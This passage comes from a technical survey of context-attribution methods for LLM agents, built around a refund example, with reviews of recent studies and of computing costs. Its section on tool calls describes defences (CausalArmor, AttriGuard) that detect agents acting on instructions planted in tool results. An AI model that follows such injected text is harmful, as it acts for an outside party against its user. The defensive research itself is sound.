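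Prefix gain could also mispredict a restart. The agent might write something like T even without M, perhaps because it learned in training that customers like refunds. If it did so in 20% of new runs, the refund's probability would be 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 0.21. The log-odds would then fall by 3.3 instead of 5. An analyst can't calculate that 20% from scores for the recorded refund, because it depends on what the agent writes before it acts.

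The total effect isn't always the sum of a direct and an indirect part. Deleting either M or T while keeping the other has no effect, yet M's total effect is 5.

An analyst can estimate a total effect without rerunning the agent by tracing influence backwards. The analyst scores the segments behind an action, picks an important earlier message that the agent wrote, and scores the segments behind that message. Tang and colleagues tried this with attention scores and with ContextCite on simulated customer-service conversations, and found that both could recover chains of influence. In the refund example, the surrogate would assign M 2.5 directly and another 2.5 through T, which adds up to the correct total. Leave-one-out would assign T a score of zero, so the trace would never reach M.

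Rerunning the agent measures total effects, which Shah says can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter. When the analyst resamples that step, the agent also makes all its later decisions again, including the one that mattered. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step where resampling still changes the distribution of outcomes. In a simulated three-step run whose middle step Shah had made decisive, this rule picked the middle step. For an edit to the context, restarting unedited runs from the same point avoids the problem, because both sets of runs then resample the same later decisions.

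### Deleting, replacing, rewording and contradicting

The shop doesn't have to delete the memory note. It could also change what the note says:

| Edit | Memory note after the edit |
|---|---|
| Delete | (nothing) |
| Replace | Most customers with late parcels want a delivery date |
| Reword | Customers who received refunds rated the service highly |
| Contradict | Past refunds earned poor ratings |

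Leave-one-out and the surrogate treat a segment as either present or absent, so their scores predict the effect of deleting it. If the segment is replaced instead, the scores account for the loss of the old text but not the effect of the new text. If the shop has already written the new note, it can put that note into the transcript and rescore the refund. This gives the direct effect in one pass, without any attribution method.

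If the new note has the same number of tokens as the old one, the analyst can estimate the effect of the replacement by using the new note's embeddings as the baseline for gradient times input. As with deletion, the estimate may be inaccurate because the gradient can change between the old embeddings and the new ones. Attention weights on the old note don't take the new text into account, so they give no comparable estimate.

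Rewording a segment separates the effect of its content from the effect of its wording. A note could have a large leave-one-out score because the model used its facts or because the model read it as an instruction. Deletion removes both the facts and the wording, so the shop can't tell from the score whether a more neutral wording would be enough.

Rewriting a segment to contradict the original can have a large effect even when deleting it has none, so a low deletion score doesn't guarantee that a segment is safe to rewrite. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) shows that attribution scores depend on whether the model also learned a segment's content in training. Suppose a shop's policy gives customers 14 days to cancel an online order, and the model already knows this rule from European consumer law. Deleting the policy may change nothing, but changing "14"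 to "30" could change what the agent tells a customer on day 20.

Even for deletion, the results depend on what else the agent has stored. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026), which trains agents to manage their memories, deleted individual memory entries and had the model answer again. The answer flipped in 68% of cases. An audit attributed most of the other cases to duplicate or nearly duplicate entries, like M and T in the refund example.

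### Does a tool call depend on text from outside?

Two security systems test whether an agent is acting on its user's request or on text returned by a tool. One rescores the recorded action, and the other makes the agent choose again.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use leave-one-out whenever an agent proposes an action with serious consequences, such as sending a message. A smaller proxy model scores the proposed action with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. The system flags a tool result S if:

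score per token(S) > score per token(user's request) − τ

At the default τ = 0, it flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. A larger τ flags more tool results. Dividing by length keeps nonzero values of τ comparable between short and long actions.

In the refund example, this rule would miss the memory note (M) even if the system treated it as outside text, because leave-one-out ranks the user message (U) above M.

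The result could be different if the agent had written T in the same response as the refund call, because Kim and colleagues score the agent's reasoning together with the call. Removing M would make the thought much less likely, so M would get a high score even if the call stayed just as likely given the thought. This scoring therefore captures some of the influence that passes through the reasoning, but not once the thought is part of the earlier context. It also counts changes in the thought's wording that don't affect what the agent does.

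Kim and colleagues flag a tool result, have another model rewrite it, replace the agent's later reasoning with a placeholder, and let the agent choose again. When they left the old reasoning in place instead, the agent took the unwanted action in 1.75% of cases, up from 0.29%, averaged over all the models they tested. Both rates are small, but the difference is what one would expect if the tool result's influence could survive in the agent's later reasoning after the result was rewritten.

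The accuracy of the scores themselves is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues couldn't compare the proxy's scores with those of the acting models, because the acting models' providers generally don't offer the necessary log-probabilities. They instead looked at how many unwanted actions were caught. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most of them, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. But these results also depend on how well the rewriting worked. The proxy also only has to score the right tool result above the user's request, so it could succeed even if its scores poorly predicted how far an action's probability would fall.

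*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the agent's own model with its earlier actions fixed but all the tool results reworded. By default, the rewording turns structured data into ordinary prose and instructions into third-person statements, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. If the model no longer proposes a call equivalent to the original, the system attributes the original call to the tool results.

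Rewording all the tool results at once prevents one from masking another's influence, as can happen with leave-one-out. But the test doesn't identify which tool result mattered. It also measures only direct effects, because the agent's earlier actions and reasoning stay in the context. If the refund agent had written T at an earlier step, rewording M would not prevent the refund.

He and colleagues also had to decide what counts as the same call. Their system requires the same tool name and identical arguments, ignoring formatting. If the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task, given what the agent proposed the second time. In one test without planted instructions, the agent completed 70.6% of tasks with this rule and 64.7% when the arguments had to match exactly. These percentages would fit a set of 34 tasks, in which case the difference would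 be only two tasks.

A test with one new run will sometimes reject a legitimate call by chance. If an agent makes a call with probability 0.88 whether or not the tool results are reworded, the call will fail to reappear 12% of the time. Longer jobs make such an error more likely. If each of 18 legitimate calls has a 98% chance of reappearing, there is a 30% chance that at least one won't. On travel tasks, which could take up to 18 tool calls, the success rate of Llama-3.3-70B fell by roughly 20% with the check on. He et al. attribute this drop, their largest of this kind, to chance variation.

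The paper doesn't report the share of individual calls that the system wrongly rejected, and task success is a poor substitute. With Gemini-2.5, for example, the agent completed 67.4% of tasks with the check and 57.6% without it, even though rejecting legitimate calls is unlikely to have helped. The system also tells the agent to group independent calls together, which may have improved the agent's performance. The system let through none of the unwanted actions in the standard tests. In a harder test with 61 cases, it missed four with Gemini-2.5 and six with Llama-3.3-70B.

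### TRACER: checking predictions against new runs

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a full edit test in *TRACER*, because they predicted the size of an edit's effect and then measured it. They worked with a data-analysis agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a large e-commerce company. When the agent's context gets too long, their system shortens each tool output by a different amount. If it removes something the agent needs, the agent has to call the tool again, which can take more tokens than the shortening saved.

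To predict this, Lin and colleagues trained a small outcome model on earlier runs. Its inputs describe the user's query, each tool output and how much of that output the system keeps. For a given output, its prediction is:

predicted effect = predicted cost with the chosen shortening − predicted cost with this output kept in full

A positive effect means that keeping the whole output would have lowered a weighted combination of later repeated tool calls and tokens.

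They then restarted the agent from saved points in runs that the outcome model had not been trained on. One set of runs used the chosen shortening, and the other kept one output in full and left the rest unchanged. Each set had three runs, paired by random seed to reduce noise. The agent was free to act differently after the restart, so the comparison measured a total effect.

| Way of shortening | Rank correlation | Overlap of top three outputs | Correct direction |
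|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting text off | 0.64 | 80% | 83% |
| Summarising | 0.73 | 86% | 88% |
| Dropping predictable clauses | 0.61 | 81% | 80% |
| All | 0.66 | 82% | 84% |

The rank correlation of 0.66 shows that a model can predict the consequences of an edit fairly well without running the agent. The other two columns are harder to interpret without a baseline. A random choice of three tool outputs would overlap with the true top three by 30% on average if there were ten outputs, and by 60% if there were five. If keeping an output in full usually lowered the later cost, always predicting a saving would get most directions right.

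Pairing the seeds may also have removed less noise than intended, because fixing seeds can't make a remote model deterministic, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With only three runs in each set, some of the disagreement between prediction and measurement must come from noise in the measurements.

The study doesn't help rank leave-one-out, surrogates, attention and gradients, because its outcome model used none of them. The model learned from what had happened after earlier shortenings. It also predicted cost rather than the agent's next action, so a different action at the same cost would register as no effect in this test.

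### What a few new runs can miss

The number of runs matters even more when most edits have little effect. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested credit signals, the scores that some training methods use to decide which steps of a run deserve reward, by rerunning agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, Zhang repeated the recorded action at least three times, letting the agent finish the task each time, then did the same with four other possible actions. Zhang measured the step's contribution as the difference in average success between the recorded action and the alternatives.

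With Qwen2.5-7B, only 30.5% of 1,768 steps had a contribution other than zero. But at 1,184 steps the agent failed every time, whichever action it took, and a few failures in a row are weak evidence that success was impossible. The highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures out of n, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs, this limit is 0.63. As Zhang says, a measured zero at these steps therefore rules out only larger differences. Twenty runs would lower the limit to 0.14, and 59 would lower it to 0.05.

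Zhang compared these contributions with two credit signals: the change in an action's log-probability when the model also sees how the run ended, and a rating by a larger language model. The median rank correlations were 0.02 and 0.11, respectively. Both results overlapped with those for randomly shuffled scores, so Zhang concluded that neither signal found the important steps better than chance.

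That conclusion is firmer for the log-probability signal than for the ratings. The confidence interval for the ratings, 0.03 to 0.17, excludes zero, and the ratings got the direction right in 60% of 139 comparisons. With 37 usable runs and such coarse measurements, the ratings could well contain a weak signal. The log-probability signal had a correlation of 0.75 with the probability the model already assigned to the action, so it mostly reflected that probability rather than the action's effect.

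These signals score an agent's steps rather than segments of its context, so their failure isn't direct evidence against the four attribution methods. But it shows that a score computed from log-probabilities can look reasonable and still be almost unrelated to what happens when the agent runs again.

### An experiment that would compare the four methods

There appears to be no published study that tests leave-one-out, surrogates, attention and gradients on how well they predict the actions of rerun agents. Qian and colleagues compared three of the four, leaving out attention, but they judged them against labelled sentences. An experiment that settled the matter would need an acting model whose internal computation is open to the researchers, as well as tools they can reset. It could work as follows:

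1. Record a few hundred runs and choose one action in each. Compute every method's scores before making any edits.
2. Fix the edits in advance, without looking at the scores. Include single deletions, deletions of pairs that repeat each other, replacements, rewordings and contradictions.
3. Make each edit twice. Keep the later transcript fixed in one version, and restart the agent just after the edited segment in the other.
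4. Run each version many times, and run the unedited context equally often from the same points.
5. Sort the resulting actions into categories by a rule fixed in advance, such as refund, tracking link and anything else.
6. Compare the predicted probability of each category with what the agent did.

Fixing the edits in advance matters because a researcher who deletes only the segments one method ranks highly will mostly test that method. Including replacements and rewordings reduces the advantage ablation methods have in tests that delete text. The two versions in the third step separate direct from total effects.

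The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Twenty runs with an edit and twenty without would easily be enough to detect a fall from 0.88 to 0.05. For a fall from 0.88 to 0.70, the standard error of the difference would be 0.13, which is too large to detect a fall of 0.18 reliably. With 100 runs of each, the standard error would be 0.056.

The unedited runs show how often the agent changes its action by chance. Comparing one half of these runs with the other also gives a limit on how well any prediction method could do. Edits that can't affect the result are another useful control. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* deleted the 74.6% of memory entries that, according to the logs, no part of the process had read, and accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. A larger change would have suggested a fault in the test.

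The researchers would also have to turn scores into probabilities. For leave-one-out and the surrogate, they can subtract the score from the original log-odds. Attention and gradient-norm scores aren't in log-odds, so the researchers would have to learn a conversion from separate runs, and they should allow the other methods the same adjustment. To predict a third action, such as the voucher, they can use the ablation methods to score that action under the same removals. They can use a contrastive gradient to compare two actions, but to use attention weights they would have to run the model on the text of each alternative.

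A suitable measure for the predictions is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with 1 if the action occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25. Over many runs of the refund agent, the expected scores for deleting M would be:

| Method | Predicted probability of a refund | Brier score, T kept | Brier score, restarted before T |
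|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Surrogate | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Prefix gain | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the two versions, so averaging across versions would hide the most useful result. The ranking could also reverse between kinds of edit, so the researchers should report each kind separately.

The comparison also needs simple baselines. One baseline could always predict that nothing will change, which in this case gives the same scores as leave-one-out. Another could pick the segment just before the action, which did about as well as prefix gain on the labelled runs from Chen and colleagues. *GraphOPD* (2026) includes a random score in its plan for testing credit signals, and measures how many of the top 10% of steps by score are also in the top 10% by measured effect. Edits to the same run are not independent, so researchers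 should calculate uncertainty from the number of runs, not the number of edits.

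## Computing cost and access to the acting model

The experiment described above assumes an acting model that researchers can open up and a budget for thousands of runs. A shop that wants to explain one refund probably has neither. The methods differ both in how much they compute for each action and in what they need from the model:

| Method | New computation for each action | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
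| Leave-one-out | One forward pass per segment | Log-probabilities of supplied text |
| Prefix gain | One shorter forward pass per segment | Log-probabilities of supplied text |
| Linear surrogate | 32 to 256 forward passes | Log-probabilities of supplied text |
| Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | The model's parameters |
| Attention | None with stored weights, otherwise part of a forward pass | Attention weights or hidden states |

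For the first three methods, the interface has to return log-probabilities for text that the analyst supplies. Log-probabilities for newly generated tokens aren't enough, because the model may not generate the recorded action again after part of the context is removed.

### A worked example with 200 segments

The number of passes is a poor guide to cost, because some passes cover much more text than others. Suppose a trajectory has 200 segments of 100 tokens each and the acting model has 70 billion parameters. The example also assumes that:

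- a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the estimate that Liu and colleagues used for AttriBoT, which ignores the extra cost of attention in long contexts
- a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb
- the action is short, and its score with the full context is already available
- the surrogate deletes half of the segments each time.

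One forward pass over the full context then takes 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations. In units of that pass, the costs are:

| Method | Cost in full passes |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 199 |
| Prefix gain | 100 |
| Surrogate, 256 removals | 128 |
| Surrogate, 32 removals | 16 |
| Gradients | 3 |

Doubling the number of segments would quadruple the computation for leave-one-out, which would need twice as many passes over contexts twice as long. The computation would only double for gradients and for a surrogate with a fixed number of removals.

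Gradient methods save less time than their pass counts suggest. Liu and colleagues timed their gradient method, which is built around an auditor's question, on agent trajectories that needed 41 leave-one-out passes on average. Across three small proxy models, it took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per question, compared with 9.6 to 12.9 for leave-one-out and 9.9 to 16.0 for a surrogate with 64 removals. The method used only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it took as long as about nine leave-one-out passes on every proxy.

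### AttriBoT's three savings

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out by processing fewer tokens in each pass, making fewer passes, and using a smaller model.

The first way to reduce computation is to reuse attention's keys and values. In most language models, these depend only on the text up to each position, so removing segment 150 leaves the keys and values for segments 1 to 149 unchanged. AttriBoT stores them during the full pass and recomputes only segments 151 to 200. The amount recomputed ranges from the other 199 segments, when the first is removed, to only the action, when the last is removed. On average this halves the computation, from 199 full passes to the equivalent of about 100. In practice, Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, with almost no change in the scores.

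Storing keys and values also reduces the computation needed to test recent segments. Leave-one-out on the last 20 segments would take less than one full pass. Prefix gain saves even more computation. Adding a segment at the end never changes the keys and values before it, so the stored ones cover every prefix and the model only has to score the action again. For an action of 50 tokens, all 200 scores would take about half a full pass. Surrogates save little, because three-quarters of random removals delete at least one of the first two segments, and the model has to recompute almost everything after that.

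The second saving comes from removing groups before single segments:

1. Divide the 200 segments into 20 groups of ten and remove each group in turn. This costs 19 full passes.
2. Keep the two groups with the highest scores and discard the rest of the context.
3. Remove each of the remaining 20 segments in turn. This costs about two more full passes.

The total is 21 full passes, or about 10.5 with stored keys and values. But the search can discard redundant segments early. If the memory note (M) and the thought (T) were in different groups, neither would add to its group's score, and the search could drop both. If the two formed one group, the group would score 5, but each segment would score zero on its own. A high-scoring group with no high-scoring member is therefore a sign of redundancy.

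The third way to reduce compute is to have a smaller model from the same family score the recorded action. A proxy with 8 billion parameters uses 8/70 as much compute per token as the large model, though it also has to process the full context once. With all three reductions, the example takes about as much compute as 1.3 full passes of the large model, roughly 150 times less than exact leave-one-out.

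Liu and colleagues measured combined speed-ups of more than 300 times, which made scoring a response about 30 times faster than generating it. Average precision against human labels fell by 10%. The correlation between the proxies' scores and the large model's own ranged from 0.88 for a proxy with 1 billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 8 billion. The contexts in these tests averaged between about 1,200 and 4,100 tokens, so the accuracy may not hold for an agent transcript of 20,000 tokens.

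Proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, were somewhat less accurate. A more careful option is to use the proxy only to shortlist segments, then rescore them with the acting model. Rescoring 20 segments adds about two full passes, but it requires log-probabilities from the acting model.

### Why fast attention code doesn't store the weights

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* reports running times for AT2, which learns how much each attention head should count. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, AT2 took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. From these figures, the backward pass seems to have taken about four times as long as the forward pass. If so, gradients would take the equivalent of five full passes in the worked example instead of three.

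AT2 often has to recompute the attention weights because fast attention code, such as FlashAttention, doesn't keep them. FlashAttention processes the table of weights in small blocks and discards each block after adding its contribution to the output. The full table has an entry for every pair of tokens in every head, so with 20,000 tokens, 1,024 heads and two bytes per entry, it would take up about 800 gigabytes. Attribution needs only the rows for the action's tokens, which AT2 recomputes from the model's hidden states. For 50 tokens, these rows take up about 2 gigabytes.

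AT2 needs little computation per action, but it must first be trained, which takes 64,000 forward passes. If all passes were equally long, training would take as much computation as explaining 2,000 actions with 32 removals each, or 250 actions with 256 removals each. For a shop investigating one refund, training would take more computation than it saved.

Summing the attention weights requires no training, but its accuracy depends on the model. When Liu and colleagues repeated their AttriBoT tests with Qwen 2.5 72B, attention summing was the only baseline that AttriBoT didn't clearly beat for the same computing time. The average precision of attention summing was about 10 percentage points higher than with Llama 70B.

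### Why gradients run out of memory

Computing gradients over a long transcript can require more memory than is available. Qian and colleagues ran out of memory on some agent cases with Llama-3.1-70B. During a forward pass alone, the program can discard most of a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass works from the last layer to the first and needs those results again, so the program has to keep them.

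Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and represents each token by 8,192 numbers in each layer. Storing these numbers for 20,000 tokens takes about 26 gigabytes, at two bytes per number. A backward pass normally needs several times that, in addition to 140 gigabytes for the model's parameters. To save memory, the program can store only these numbers and recompute the other intermediate results, which adds roughly one more forward pass. Using a small proxy model also reduces memory use, but the gradients then describe the proxy rather than the acting model.

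### When the interface returns only text

If the shop can't get log-probabilities, it can delete a segment, have the agent choose its next action many times, and count the refunds. Twenty attempts for each of 200 segments would take 4,000 calls, plus 20 with the unedited context. Removing groups of segments first, as AttriBoT does, would cut the total to about 800.

Sampling is much less sensitive than scoring. If removing a segment lowers an action's probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall by 2.3, which a single scoring pass would reveal. With 100 samples, the chance of seeing at least one different action rises only from 10% to 63%.

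Another option is to measure how similar the new output is to the old one. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for short answers to questions, using a small model that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This would be risky for tool calls, because refunds of 20 and 200 euros could look almost identical. Qian and colleagues instead suggest comparing the action with the context so far. This requires no access to the acting model, but it could give the policy (P) a high score just because the policy mentions refunds.

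If the agent wrote the segment, the analyst can have the agent write it again instead of deleting it. This avoids leaving a gap in the context, but Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, identifies several ways it can mislead. Mahale analyses an invented chain in which a retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through a later tool call, while two other steps have no effect. The irrelevant first step gets exactly the same score as the retrieval, which fits Shah's warning that resampling can make an irrelevant early step appear to matter.

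Reusing the original random draws for the later steps gives the irrelevant steps a score of zero, but few outside users could do this through an interface. Even with the same draws, the retrieval scores exactly zero in about one run in ten, when its direct and indirect effects cancel.

Resampling also fails if the agent writes the same text every time, because the measured effect is then zero even if the action depends entirely on that text. Mahale calls this "the absence of a measurement" and recommends checking how often resampling changed the step. These results are mathematical and concern an artificial chain, so they don't show how often the problems occur in deployed agents.

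### Using a proxy model

A proxy can provide log-probabilities or gradients when the acting model can't, but the analyst needs some reason to trust its scores. Liu and colleagues tested this for classification, multiple-choice questions and short answers. Their explanations used 1,000 altered inputs each, so explaining 50 outputs of GPT-4o would have taken 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They replaced these with explanations from cheaper models, subject to two checks:

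1. On a sample of up to 50 inputs, the proxy's explanations must predict the expensive model's behaviour at least 90% as well as that model's own explanations do.
2. For each new input, both models must give the same output.

Explanations that passed the checks retained more than 90% of the accuracy and cut costs by 88.2%. The first check already required 90%, so the saving is the more informative result. That check also requires explanations from the expensive model, so there is a net saving only when there are many outputs to explain. For agents, requiring both models to produce the same output would exclude many long tool calls, and two models can choose the same action for different reasons.

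Liu and colleagues, in their work on auditors' questions, found that a good proxy may not need to choose the same actions as the acting model. They used 255 questions about actions by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that could also score its own actions. To measure agreement, they had each model choose an action from the same context and compared its tool and arguments with the recorded call. Granite models with 2 and 8 billion parameters matched the recorded actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B. Yet with the gradient method, both Granite models ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did. Leave-one-out scores didn't improve steadily with agreement either.

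This supports using proxies to search a transcript, but it doesn't show that their gradients explain the acting model's actions better than its own gradients do. As in the earlier ZIP code example, a label can mark the first mention of a value even if the model copied a later one. A proxy that favoured the first mention would then match the labels better but explain Qwen3.5-9B worse. The acting model's gradients could also just be noisy, and a comparison of five models can't settle which of these is the reason the proxies scored better.

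Proxy scores are most likely to explain the acting model when the context largely determines the output, as in question answering. They are least reliable when the acting model has an unusual tendency, which may be what the auditor wants to find. Suppose ratings influenced a proxy much less than the acting model, so that (M or T) added 1 to the proxy's log-odds of a refund instead of 5. The proxy's log-odds with the full context would be −2, a probability of 0.12. A surrogate fitted to the proxy would give M and T weights of 0.5 each and rank the user message (U) first, with a weight of 1. These scores would be correct for the proxy but would not explain why the shop's agent issued the refund.

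The low probability of 0.12 suggests that the proxy doesn't share the acting model's reasons. A high probability would be less informative, since the proxy might assign a high probability to a refund simply because the parcel was late.

The shop can check a proxy's suggestions on its own agent. If the proxy shortlists five segments, deleting each one and running the agent 20 times takes 100 runs, plus 20 with the unedited context. If no single deletion has an effect, deleting each of the ten possible pairs takes another 200 runs. These pair tests would reveal the joint effect of M and T in the finished transcript if both were on the shortlist.
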